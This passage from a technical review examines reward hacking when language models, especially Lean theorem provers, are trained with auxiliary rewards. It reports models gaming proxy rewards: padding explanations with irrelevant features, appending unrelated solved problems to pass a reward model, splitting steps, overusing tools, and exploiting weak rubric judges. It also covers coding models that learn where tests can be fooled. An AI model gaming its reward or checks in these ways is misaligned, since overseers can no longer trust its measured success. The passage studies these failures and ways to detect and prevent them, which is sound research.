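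The true reward generally rises along the first stretch if the angle is below 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope. The path changes direction at each face, and the true reward may then start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that a decline becomes more likely as optimization continues, and less likely if the angle is small.

If the reward includes the verdict, as in K + λA, an unfinished attempt in the example outscores a finished proof only when λ is above 3.3. But the example assumes that the policy can adjust each kind of attempt independently. In a neural network, the same weights affect many theorems and kinds of attempt, so a conflict can arise at a much smaller λ, as in the gradient calculation.

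### A stopping rule for an unknown true reward

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a team that cannot measure the true reward but knows an upper bound θ on the angle. The team divides the proxy gain between successive policies by the distance between their occupancy measures. It stops as soon as this ratio drops below

sin(θ) × |R|,

where |R| is the length of the projected proxy reward. In the example, |R| is 0.65 and sin(79°) is 0.98, so the threshold is 0.64. The ratio is 0.65 on the first stretch and 0.21 after the turn, and the rule stops exactly at the peak.

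The selected policy has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the training path, over all reward functions within the angle θ. The proof assumes that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases during training. If this assumption fails, or θ is larger than necessary, the rule may stop training at a worse point, but it still prevents a decline. If θ is too small, the rule no longer guarantees this, and at worst the result is as bad as without the rule.

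Stopping early can forfeit true reward. If the kernel instead accepted only the attempts that earn 0.9, the angle would be 41 degrees, and the pass rate would rise from 33 to 60 and then to 100 per cent. The rule would still stop at 60 per cent, because the reward under some other function at the same angle would fall after the turn. It would continue only if the bound were below 19 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random transitions between at most 512 states. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10 per cent in random environments to 44 per cent in a grid with a cliff. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of cases accounted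 for most of the loss there. In a separate test on random environments, the angle explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in the size of the fall, so even a good estimate of the angle predicts little about an individual run.

### What a measurable gold signal adds

The rule assumes that nobody can measure the true reward, so it has to allow for every possible one within θ. A prover team can measure the pass rate at each checkpoint. In the original example, the team would see the pass rate fall after 40 per cent and return to that checkpoint. In the variant, it would see the pass rate still rising and continue to 100 per cent. Measuring the pass rate therefore avoids most of the loss due to caution, and the team does not need to know θ or the occupancy measure, which would be impractical to compute for a language model.

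A decline in kernel-verified success can be detected only after it has begun and has exceeded the noise, so a practical stopping rule has to specify how large a fall counts. If the team has saved earlier checkpoints, it can return to one, so late detection wastes computation but doesn't lose proofs.

A measurable gold signal can also improve the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure that trains until the stopping rule ends the run, uses the true reward to refine the proxy and tighten θ, and then resumes training. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the refinements become arbitrarily accurate.

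### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Moya and colleagues analyse rewards of 0 or 1 that give a 1 to every correct answer but also to some wrong ones. For a prover, an example would be a reward of 1 for any attempt in which no tactic raises an error. Every finished proof would receive it, but so would an error-free attempt that leaves a goal open.

Let p be the share of attempts that earn the reward, and q the share of these that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is then p(1 − q). According to their Proposition 3.1, the reward rises while correctness falls during some part of training if and only if, at some moment,

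p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

For example, let p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, with p rising by 0.02 and q by 0.03 per unit of time. The rise in acceptance adds 0.014 to correctness and the shift towards wrong answers subtracts 0.018, so correctness falls by 0.004. The inequality is just the product rule applied to p(1 − q). The proposition adds that, under exact gradient ascent on the reward, correctness can fall only while the reward rises.

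Moya and colleagues predict when q grows by separating two influences on it. The first is that accepted errors reinforce themselves in proportion to their share of accepted answers, which always pushes q up. The second is that the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or the reverse. In the simplest model, with one answer of each kind and freely adjustable probabilities, q grows exactly when accepted errors are already more common than correct answers.

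In simulations that started with q at 10 per cent, correctness rose throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the start. But with q fixed at 30 per cent, changing only the features of the rejected answers could prevent the decline or make it start earlier. A low initial error share therefore does not guarantee that correctness will keep rising.

### What verifier feedback cannot reveal

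Suppose a training log contains every problem, answer, verifier verdict and gradient, but no other information about correctness. Moya and colleagues compare two cases, one where all accepted answers are correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so the log is the same in both cases. Any alarm computed from the log therefore goes off as often when there are no errors as when there are. By a similar argument, no method can guarantee to identify which accepted answers are wrong, or to reduce their number without also losing correct ones.

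A KL penalty cannot provide this guarantee either, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. It does, however, limit how much the pass rate can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any fixed set of outcomes changes by at most d/√2, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The same bound applies to the pass rate, provided that the team measures d on the same theorems. At d = 0.1, the pass rate can change by at most 7 percentage points. At d = 1.41, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the change.

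A log of a prover's auxiliary reward cannot by itself distinguish finished proofs from error-free unfinished attempts, but adding the kernel's verdict to the log separates them. The same limit applies to errors that the kernel cannot detect, such as a formal statement that does not express the intended theorem. For these errors, the result rules out a universal guarantee, but a monitor can still be useful because knowledge of the task can exclude some possibilities.

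### Correcting training with audited samples

Moya and colleagues next add audits, which reveal whether selected accepted answers are correct. Their correction works as follows:

1. Use the audited errors to estimate the gradient h of the probability of an accepted error.
2. Remove the part of h that lies along the reward gradient g_R, leaving a perpendicular part h⊥.
3. Subtract μh⊥ from the update, where μ sets the strength of the correction.

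Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g_R, the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. By Theorem 5.1, if the audits cover all accepted errors the policy can produce, accepted errors decline and correct answers increase when μ|h⊥|² > h·g_R. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout, the error share decays exponentially from its initial value towards a limit inversely proportional to μ.

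The team tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt contained a hint that was reliable only for that pair. The model had already seen demonstrations that copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test problems had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. With the correction, correctness reached 97.2 per cent when the team audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when it audited about a quarter.

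Most of the benefit came from the audits. Under full auditing, subtracting h without the projection in step 2 reached 98.4 per cent, so projection did not improve the final result, though it did speed up learning. After five rounds, correctness on separate calibration problems was 85.0 per cent with projection and 65.6 per cent without.

Because the kernel can check every attempt in a prover, the elementary derivation suggests a simpler correction. Whenever g_A opposes g_K, the team removes the component of g_A along g_K, and the pass rate rises at the rate |g_K|². This needs a usable estimate of g_K. If every attempt in a batch fails, the estimate is zero and gives no direction to remove from g_A.

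### From idealized training to large language models

Pinsker's inequality and the limits on verifier feedback both apply directly to large language models. The inequality holds for any two probability distributions, and the proof about identical logs works for any training procedure that uses only the logged information, including GRPO.

The gradient results are exact only for continuous training with exact gradients, a fixed reward and a fixed set of problems. Moya and colleagues checked the effect of finite steps in a simulation with four trainable parameters. At the largest learning rate, the measured quantities differed from their values under continuous training by about 0.01, and smaller rates reduced the difference. This supports the approximation in a simple setting but does not show that it holds for a model with billions of weights. A curriculum violates the assumption of a fixed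 set of problems, and replacing easy theorems with hard ones lowers the training pass rate even when the model has not changed.

The experiment on Qwen2-0.5B shows that reward and correctness can diverge in a real language model under GRPO. It cannot show how often this happens, because the task made the error easy to find and the model had practised it beforehand. The 19.3 per cent figure from Karwowski and colleagues depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for provers either. Their geometry suggests watching most closely after the model has eliminated its obvious failures, because further auxiliary gain may then have to come from attempts that would otherwise have become proofs.

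## Controlled experiments in which true success was known

Many auxiliary rewards for provers score individual steps or check the format of the output, whereas the reward models in the chatbot experiments scored whole answers. Five studies outside theorem proving are closer to the prover setting. Each trained language models on a reward for steps, explanations or checklist items, and also recorded a more trusted measure of success. In at least one run of each study, the proxy reward rose while the trusted measure fell. The trusted measures range in quality from an exact computation to the judgement of other language models.

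### Explanations with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* has the most reliable trusted measure. The model must explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. The rules depend on ten features of the request, including the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and determine exactly which features settle each decision.

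Suppose the rules block every email that contains passwords and goes to a public web domain. For such an email, these two features guarantee the decision whatever the other eight are, and neither is enough alone. The paper calls such a set a minimal sufficient reason. A decision can have several. The true reward for an explanation combines two quantities:

- Precision P: the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
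- Recall R: the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the two relevant features scores 1. Adding six irrelevant features lowers P to 0.25 while R stays at 1, so the score falls to 0.4.

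The team trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on this exact reward or on deliberately flawed versions of it. One flawed version, the sufficiency reward, measures only how far the cited features determine the decision, so the padded explanation gets the maximum score. Each run lasted 150 steps and compared explanations within groups of eight, as in GRPO. The final test used 96 cases from four sets of rules outside the training data. The starting model's true reward on these cases was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

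| Training reward | Final true reward | Features cited, first 20 steps to last 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
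| Computed from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Citations read by another language model | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

At the end of the first sufficiency run, the proxy score on the test cases was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and received a proxy score of 1.00 and a true reward of 0.55. Word counts would not have revealed the padding, because the average length of the explanations fell from 65 to 57 words over the run.

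The fall of 0.064 is about 2.4 standard errors, if the two evaluations count as independent. On average, the sufficiency runs ended 0.218 below the runs with the exact reward. Only 0.078 of this gap was a decline from the starting model, and the other 0.140 was improvement that the same model would have made with the exact reward. A plot of proxy and true reward from a single run cannot show this missed improvement, so a prover team also needs an outcome-only control run.

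### Inaccurate rewards that did little harm

Some flawed rewards worked almost as well as the exact one. With one rule missing, the training reward near the end of the two runs was only 0.619 and 0.458, far below the true reward on the test cases. But this reward was usually still higher for better explanations than for worse ones, and the group-relative advantage depends mostly on that ranking. Training can therefore go well despite a large gap between the proxy and the true reward, particularly if the proxy is too low.

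Rewarding only the correct decision caused a different problem. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so all eight in a group usually received the same reward and the advantage was zero. The model received no update in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward drifted slightly below its starting value while the proxy score stayed at 1.000.

Once random errors affected 15 per cent of the features, they lowered true reward as much as the sufficiency reward did, but the model did not learn to pad its explanations. The explanations became less accurate, with no consistent direction to the errors. Gaming and a noisy training signal can therefore both lower true reward, but the number of features cited distinguishes them.

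The team repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and added a second base model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency reward led to a lower true reward than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the reduction ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Differences in the number of trainable parameters and in numerical precision did not explain why it was smaller. The reduction was 0.087 for a version of Phi-3.5-mini with more preparatory training and 0.017 for the weaker version, so a model may need some competence before it can exploit the reward.

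The exact score is limited by its reliance on a fixed program, which has to recognize the features a text cites before the oracle can judge them. The combined score can also hide padding. When the team tested the models on real access policies, the model from a sufficiency run had the highest average score, 0.779, because it cited nearly every relevant feature, but its precision of 0.702 was about the lowest of all the models. Separate curves for precision and recall show this change in behaviour.

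### Loopholes in format and step counts

Models can satisfy learned rewards, as well as fixed rules, without doing the task. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, using rewards from learned models with 14 billion parameters. An outcome model gave only a final verdict on each solution. A process model judged every step before giving its verdict, and another version also wrote out its reasoning for each judgement. The trusted measure was accuracy on competition problems whose known answers were not used in the reward.

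The standard setup gave a reward only if the solution contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. When the team removed this format check, both process models gave rewards of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. The run with the outcome model progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

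The policy had learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, it had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204, but the policy answered 2.5, the walking speed it had calculated, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The reward model gave the whole response a score of 1.0.

With the format check in place, training with rewards from the process model that wrote out its reasoning gave an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for rewards based on the true answers. A learned process reward can therefore help, even though the same reward failed completely without the check. The check multiplied the verdict, so correct format alone earned nothing. Many format rewards for provers work differently. Ji and colleagues, for example, add theirs as a separate term,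 so a failed proof can still earn it.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to reward individual steps. One formula was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the learned model supplies both the step judgements and the verdict, which is 1 or 0. Suppose a failed solution has five steps and one is wrong. It earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the four correct steps into 19, the same solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. The mathematics has not improved, but GRPO will prefer the second version if all the attempts in the group fail.

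The policy learned to split its steps. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, but at training step 270 it took 39 steps to reach the same answer. This reward formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that the team compared.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution. Without a further penalty, the policy put the whole solution into a single step, because one step judged correct then earned the full reward. Whether the number of steps rose or fell therefore depended on the formula. A team should log the number of steps whenever a reward depends on it.

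### When true success is part of the reward

In the runs described so far, the flawed reward replaced the true one. Prover teams usually add auxiliary reward to the kernel's verdict instead. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied this arrangement with an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks. An outcome score measured the finished edit, and a language model scored each turn on the way to it. The two scores entered the update as

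outcome advantage + λ × process advantage,

after separate normalization. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another, it was 0.5 until update 20 and then declined to zero by update 30.

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The following results come from the final models on 81 tasks from films outside the training data. Content Selection means choosing the right shots, and Fine Cut means adding sound and transitions to an existing edit.

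| Training | Content Selection | Fine Cut | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts stopped by a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Declining process weight | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The agent had learned to keep inspecting footage and calling tools, often until it reached a limit without delivering a result. Rewarding each of these actions was reasonable because they are useful in moderation, but the agent took too many of them. A prover that earns reward for valid tactics could similarly use up its token limit before it closes the last goal, so the share of truncated attempts is worth recording.

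The outcome score had the larger weight but did not prevent the decline. A plain sum K + λA limits such losses, but that limit does not apply when each signal is normalized separately.

Language models judged part of the outcome on some tasks and the whole outcome on Fine Cut. On Content Selection, a fixed formula compared the chosen shots with those in the released trailer, so language-model judging does not explain why training with the fixed process weight left the agent worse than before.

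The same process reward improved Fine Cut, even with the fixed weight. This was by far the longest task, and Zhao and colleagues found that the untrained agent's attempts mixed good and bad turns much more than on the other tasks. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so scoring each turn adds more information when good and bad turns are mixed. If provers behave similarly, auxiliary reward could help on long proofs and hurt on short ones in the same run. An average over all theorems might then show no change, so a team should also plot results by proof length or difficulty.

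The declining weight gave the best overall score, but the team chose its timing after seeing the curves from the fixed-weight run. Another task may need a different schedule. A prover team could use the pass rate to decide when to lower λ, but the experimenters did not test such a rule.

### A process reward that predicts success

A process reward can fail even when it is trained only on true outcomes. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet within 30 actions, and the game determines whether the agent succeeded.

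The process reward estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. To train it, Choudhury ran the current policy many times and recorded the outcomes. If the policy took the same action in the same situation in ten recorded games and won seven, the training target for that action was about 0.7, apart from a discount for later success. The equivalent for a prover would be a learned estimate of the chance that a partial proof leads to a finished one.

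With a process reward trained on 10,000 games, the success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82 to 70 per cent, while the process reward on validation tasks continued to rise. Choudhury suggests that such failures may occur because the policy drifts too far from the recorded games or because there are too few of them.

Choudhury's full procedure retrains the process reward on games played by the latest policy. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9 to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 per cent. This is consistent with what Gao and colleagues expected, that fresh labels should delay overoptimization, but it does not test their formula.

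### The exploitation rate

A gap between proxy and gold scores accumulates errors from the whole run, including those present before training, so it does not show how much of the model's latest progress is genuine. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a measure that counts only new credit.

Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, a single language model judged which criteria an answer met. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, a panel of three stronger models judged the same answers with the same rubric. The exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

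Σ w N J / Σ w N,

where the sums cover all the criteria for all test questions, and w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not do so at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

For example, take four criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, current checkpoint | Panel, current checkpoint | Counts as |
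| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | met | met | all reject | not new |
| B | not met | met | all accept | new and genuine |
| C | not met | met | all accept | new and genuine |
| D | not met | met | all reject | new and false |

The exploitation rate is one third. Simply comparing the two scores would also count the error on criterion A, which gives no information about what the model has just learned.

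Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. The weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. The rate increased by much the same amount when they repeated the weak-judge medical runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

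Results on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, support the panel's assessment. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes mistakes will give some false credit at the first checkpoint even when the improvement is genuine. However, the rate can also rise because genuine gains are running out. If 60 new credits are genuine and 40 are false, the rate is 40 per cent. If later only 20 are genuine and 40 are still false, the rate is 67 per cent, although the amount of false credit has not changed. A log should therefore include both counts as well as the rate.

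Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the measured rate a low estimate, if the panel is right. The panel is imperfect, although it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Each configuration had only one training run, so the results do not show how much the rate would vary between runs.

In 36 per cent of the cases of false credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In most of the rest, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that did not make the required point. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, so the model was drawing more of the same errors from the judge rather than exploiting a single new one.

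The exploitation rate cannot detect faults in the rubric, because both judges apply the same one. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and the trained model wrote more complete but longer and less accurate answers. For a prover, the equivalent problem is a faulty formal statement.

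### Warnings without a trusted measure

Some of these studies also looked for warning signs that do not require the gold signal. Choudhury trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. But models trained on similar data can have the same flaws, and all of their scores rose during training, which gave no warning.

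Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with what they call the self-internalization gap. They calculate it in three steps:

1. The current model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt.
2. The team computes the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to these answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. The gap is the value without the rubric minus the value with it.

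The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model's unaided answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. The method requires a written description of a good answer for each problem. A proof plan might work for a prover, but this would need to be tested separately.

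*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* instead examines the reward before training begins. The team wrote test explanations of known quality and measured the selection error s, the probability that a reward gives the worse of two texts the higher score, with ties counted as half an error. The reward that checks only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward had a selection error of 0.208.

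In the original runs, the loss of true reward compared with the exact-reward runs was roughly

β × s × u,

where u is the share of training steps that produced an update. The constant β was 1.81 for rewards that tend to score explanations too high and 0.77 for those that score them too low. In the repeated experiment, the two constants were 0.565 and 0.175. The exact values therefore did not carry over, but rewards that score too high were more harmful in both sets of runs. The paper's explanation is that a reward of this kind pays for a particular bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas a reward that is too low mostly wastes good attempts.

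A prover team could run the same kind of audit on saved proof attempts. The team would pair accepted proofs with rejected attempts at the same theorem, add useless tactics to some of the rejected attempts, and count how often the auxiliary reward ranks the rejected one higher. This requires no training and would show whether the reward favours padding.

Signals inside the model may warn of gaming during training. In coding tasks with tests that a model could fool, models learned to predict what the tests would accept and where this differed from a correct solution before they regularly exploited the difference. Measurements of this ability predicted how soon gaming would begin and how severe it would be. The ability persisted where a trusted reward suppressed open gaming, so a good pass rate does not guarantee that a model would behave well under a different reward.

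### What carries over to provers

The experiment with the exact oracle is the closest match to training a theorem prover. The oracle scored every attempt during training, as the kernel can, and most of the flawed rewards were fixed rules. The sufficiency reward was also computed correctly, because the padded explanations did contain enough features to determine the decision. Similarly, every tactic in a padded proof attempt can be valid, so checking that the auxiliary reward is computed correctly will not reveal this kind of gaming.

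One important difference is that the flawed runs did not use the true reward. The video-editing experiment included true success in the reward, and performance still declined. But its process reward came from a language model judging a very different activity, so the weight of 0.5 and the turning point at update 30 have no special meaning for provers.

The results on learned judges apply less directly to fixed rewards for valid tactics or closed goals. A policy may learn to produce text that leads a language model to credit an implied claim or an unrelated solution, but a rule that counts goals can't be misled in this way. The results therefore matter mainly to teams that use a learned model to rate proof steps or plans. Choudhury's experiment is the most relevant to them, because success in the game is definite and the process reward is meant to predict it.

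The exploitation rate also needs adapting. If a learned judge predicts that a whole proof is correct, the kernel can replace the panel, and each proof it rejects is a definite error by the judge. Credit for partial progress is different, because a failed attempt can contain a good first step. A team can still compute the share of newly earned auxiliary credit that comes from rejected attempts, but a high share is not by itself evidence of gaming. It is more suspicious if it rises while the pass rate stays flat or falls. Some credit also appears and disappears by chance in sampling, and comparing two batches from the same checkpoint would show how much.

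A fall in true success can have causes other than the auxiliary reward. In an early version of the exact-oracle experiment, with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of the gradient, even a run trained on the exact reward dropped to a true reward of 0.401. If an outcome-only control run declines in the same way, the optimizer is probably the cause. If only the run with auxiliary reward declines, and its attempts also contain more useless tactics or reach the length limit more often, gaming is the more likely explanation.

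## Lean prover runs that report both signals

No prover team appears to have published auxiliary reward, verified success on held-out theorems and KL distance for the same run, but several have published some of these measurements for Lean. Their runs differ mainly in what receives the auxiliary reward: tactics in any proof attempt, accepted proofs only, or a second model that invents practice theorems.

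### Reward for valid tactics

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 examples with four attempts at each. They compared three rewards: the kernel's verdict alone, a tactic score alone, and both together. The verdict-only runs serve as controls.

Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, while tactics in rejected attempts receive the penalties of −0.05 and −0.1 described earlier. An attempt that exceeds Lean's time limit scores 0 on both the verdict and the tactics. The algorithm subtracts the group's pass rate from the tactic score and adds the result to the usual advantage at each tactic's first token, normally its name. In the combined version, these first tokens receive the following advantages.

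| Attempt | One of four attempts accepted | None accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 2.48 | |
| Rejected, tactic before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| Rejected, tactic from the first error onwards | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Timed out | −0.83 | 0 |

When one attempt succeeds, the verdict affects the score much more than tactic validity does. An accepted proof scores more than 3 points higher than a rejected one, while a valid tactic scores only 0.05 higher than an invalid one.

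This design scores nothing in a rejected attempt above zero, which removes the most obvious way to game a reward for valid tactics, padding failed attempts with valid steps. On theorems it never proves, the model can still exploit the reward by stopping before the step that would cause an error, or by writing a tactic that runs until Lean times out. The average length of attempts stayed stable in all three versions, which is some evidence against stopping short. However, length may not reveal stalling, because a tactic that stalls Lean can be very short, and the paper's training plots do not include the share of time-outs.

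### Two curves that share a component

In Kim and Yun's training curves, the outcome reward improves gradually when the prover is trained on the verdict alone, then levels off at a relatively low value. When the prover is trained on the tactic score alone, that score levels off early. When it is trained on both, the outcome reward and the tactic score keep rising.

The joint rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tactic score contains the kernel's verdict. Let p be the pass rate and v the share of tactics in rejected attempts that come before the first error. Leaving time-outs aside and weighting all attempts equally, the average tactic score is

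p − (1 − p)(0.05v + 0.1(1 − v)).

At p = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the score is 0.248. If the pass rate rises to 0.4 with v unchanged, the score rises by 0.108. If the pass rate stays at 0.3 and the model eliminates every invalid tactic, the score rises by only 0.018. The tactic curve is therefore mostly a second plot of the pass rate, and a team would learn more from v computed only on rejected attempts.

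Even the run trained on the tactic score alone uses the verdict, because that score includes a 1 for accepted proofs. The run is therefore not truly comparable to the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the policy optimized only a proxy. A closer match would use only the scores of −0.05 and −0.1.

The smoothing could also hide a short decline in the curves. Kim and Yun used a factor of 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 points.

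### Held-out results at the final checkpoint

The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within 64 attempts on the test halves of miniF2F and of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Verdict only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
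| Tactic score only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

The combined reward never did worse than the verdict alone, so these results show no sign that the tactic score reduced the number of theorems proved. But the gains are small. On miniF2F, where one theorem is 0.4 percentage points, STP-Lean proved about three more theorems with the combined reward and the DeepSeek model about one more. On ProofNet, STP-Lean proved no more and the DeepSeek model about two more.

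STP-Lean shows the only apparent decline, which is also small. It proved about two fewer ProofNet theorems after training on the tactic score alone. The same model scored 18.3 per cent with 32 attempts and 17.9 per cent with 64. Extra attempts cannot reduce the number of theorems proved, so this difference must come from sampling.

All these figures come from final checkpoints, so the table would not show if held-out success peaked halfway through a run and then fell.

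A further experiment casts doubt on how much the model learned from the validity of individual steps. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a rejected attempt the same score of −0.1, whether or not it was valid. STP-Lean still reached 58.7 per cent on miniF2F, keeping more than half of its advantage over training on the verdict alone. On ProofNet it scored 18.1 per cent, about two theorems below the standard version. When Kim and Yun instead spread the tactic credit over all of a tactic's tokens, the miniF2F result was 57.8 per cent, no better than with the verdict alone. Much of the miniF2F gain may therefore come from extra weight on the names of tactics in accepted proofs, rather than from information about which steps in rejected attempts were valid.

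### Nine valid steps that lead nowhere

One failure of the trained model illustrates the difference between a valid step and a useful one. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions f on the integers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all a and b. The theorem is that these are exactly the zero function and the functions f(z) = 2z + c. The model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed, because it cannot handle a goal about an unknown function and all integers. The nine equations were correct, but a finite number of cases cannot settle a claim about every integer.

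Kim and Yun's formula penalizes the steps before `omega`, although they write that their method does not. Each of these steps scores −0.05, half the penalty for `omega`, and subtracting the pass rate can only lower that score. The method's main weakness is that the nine substitutions score the same as nine useful steps would in another rejected attempt.

The first-error rule can also penalize sound tactics. The theorem is an equivalence, and after the failed `omega` the attempt moves on to the converse, which does not depend on the first half. Every tactic in the converse scores −0.1 because it comes after the error, even if it is sound.

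This example is not evidence of gaming, because the nine steps earned no positive credit and a single attempt cannot show whether training made such steps more common. Provers also write useless tactics without any tactic reward. One failed proof by the original STP model ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`, which do nothing because no goals remain. To measure the effect of training, a team would have to compare how often such steps occur before training, after training, and in the control run.

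Kim and Yun also relate their scores to potential-based shaping, a technique that would rule out some kinds of gaming. It assigns a fixed potential to each state of a proof and rewards each step with the change in potential. The rewards in an attempt then add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so taking extra steps does not by itself increase the total. Under standard assumptions, adding these rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

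The tactic scores do not come from a fixed potential of this kind. An accepted proof with three tactics scores 3 in total, while a rejected attempt at the same theorem with four valid tactics and one error scores −0.3. If both end at a potential of zero, as in the paper's construction, the theorem's initial potential would have to be −3 for the accepted proof and 0.3 for the rejected attempt. Kim and Yun accordingly offer the connection as an interpretation and claim no guarantee.

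There is even less evidence about the penalty for omitted lemmas that Ren and colleagues used early in training DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They report that enforcing the plan improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but they don't plot the penalty separately or compare the results with a run that lacked it. A prover might avoid the penalty by stating the planned lemmas without using them. Some of the model's accepted proofs also turned out to be invalid, so a comparison would need a corrected pass rate as well.

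### Bonuses for accepted proofs

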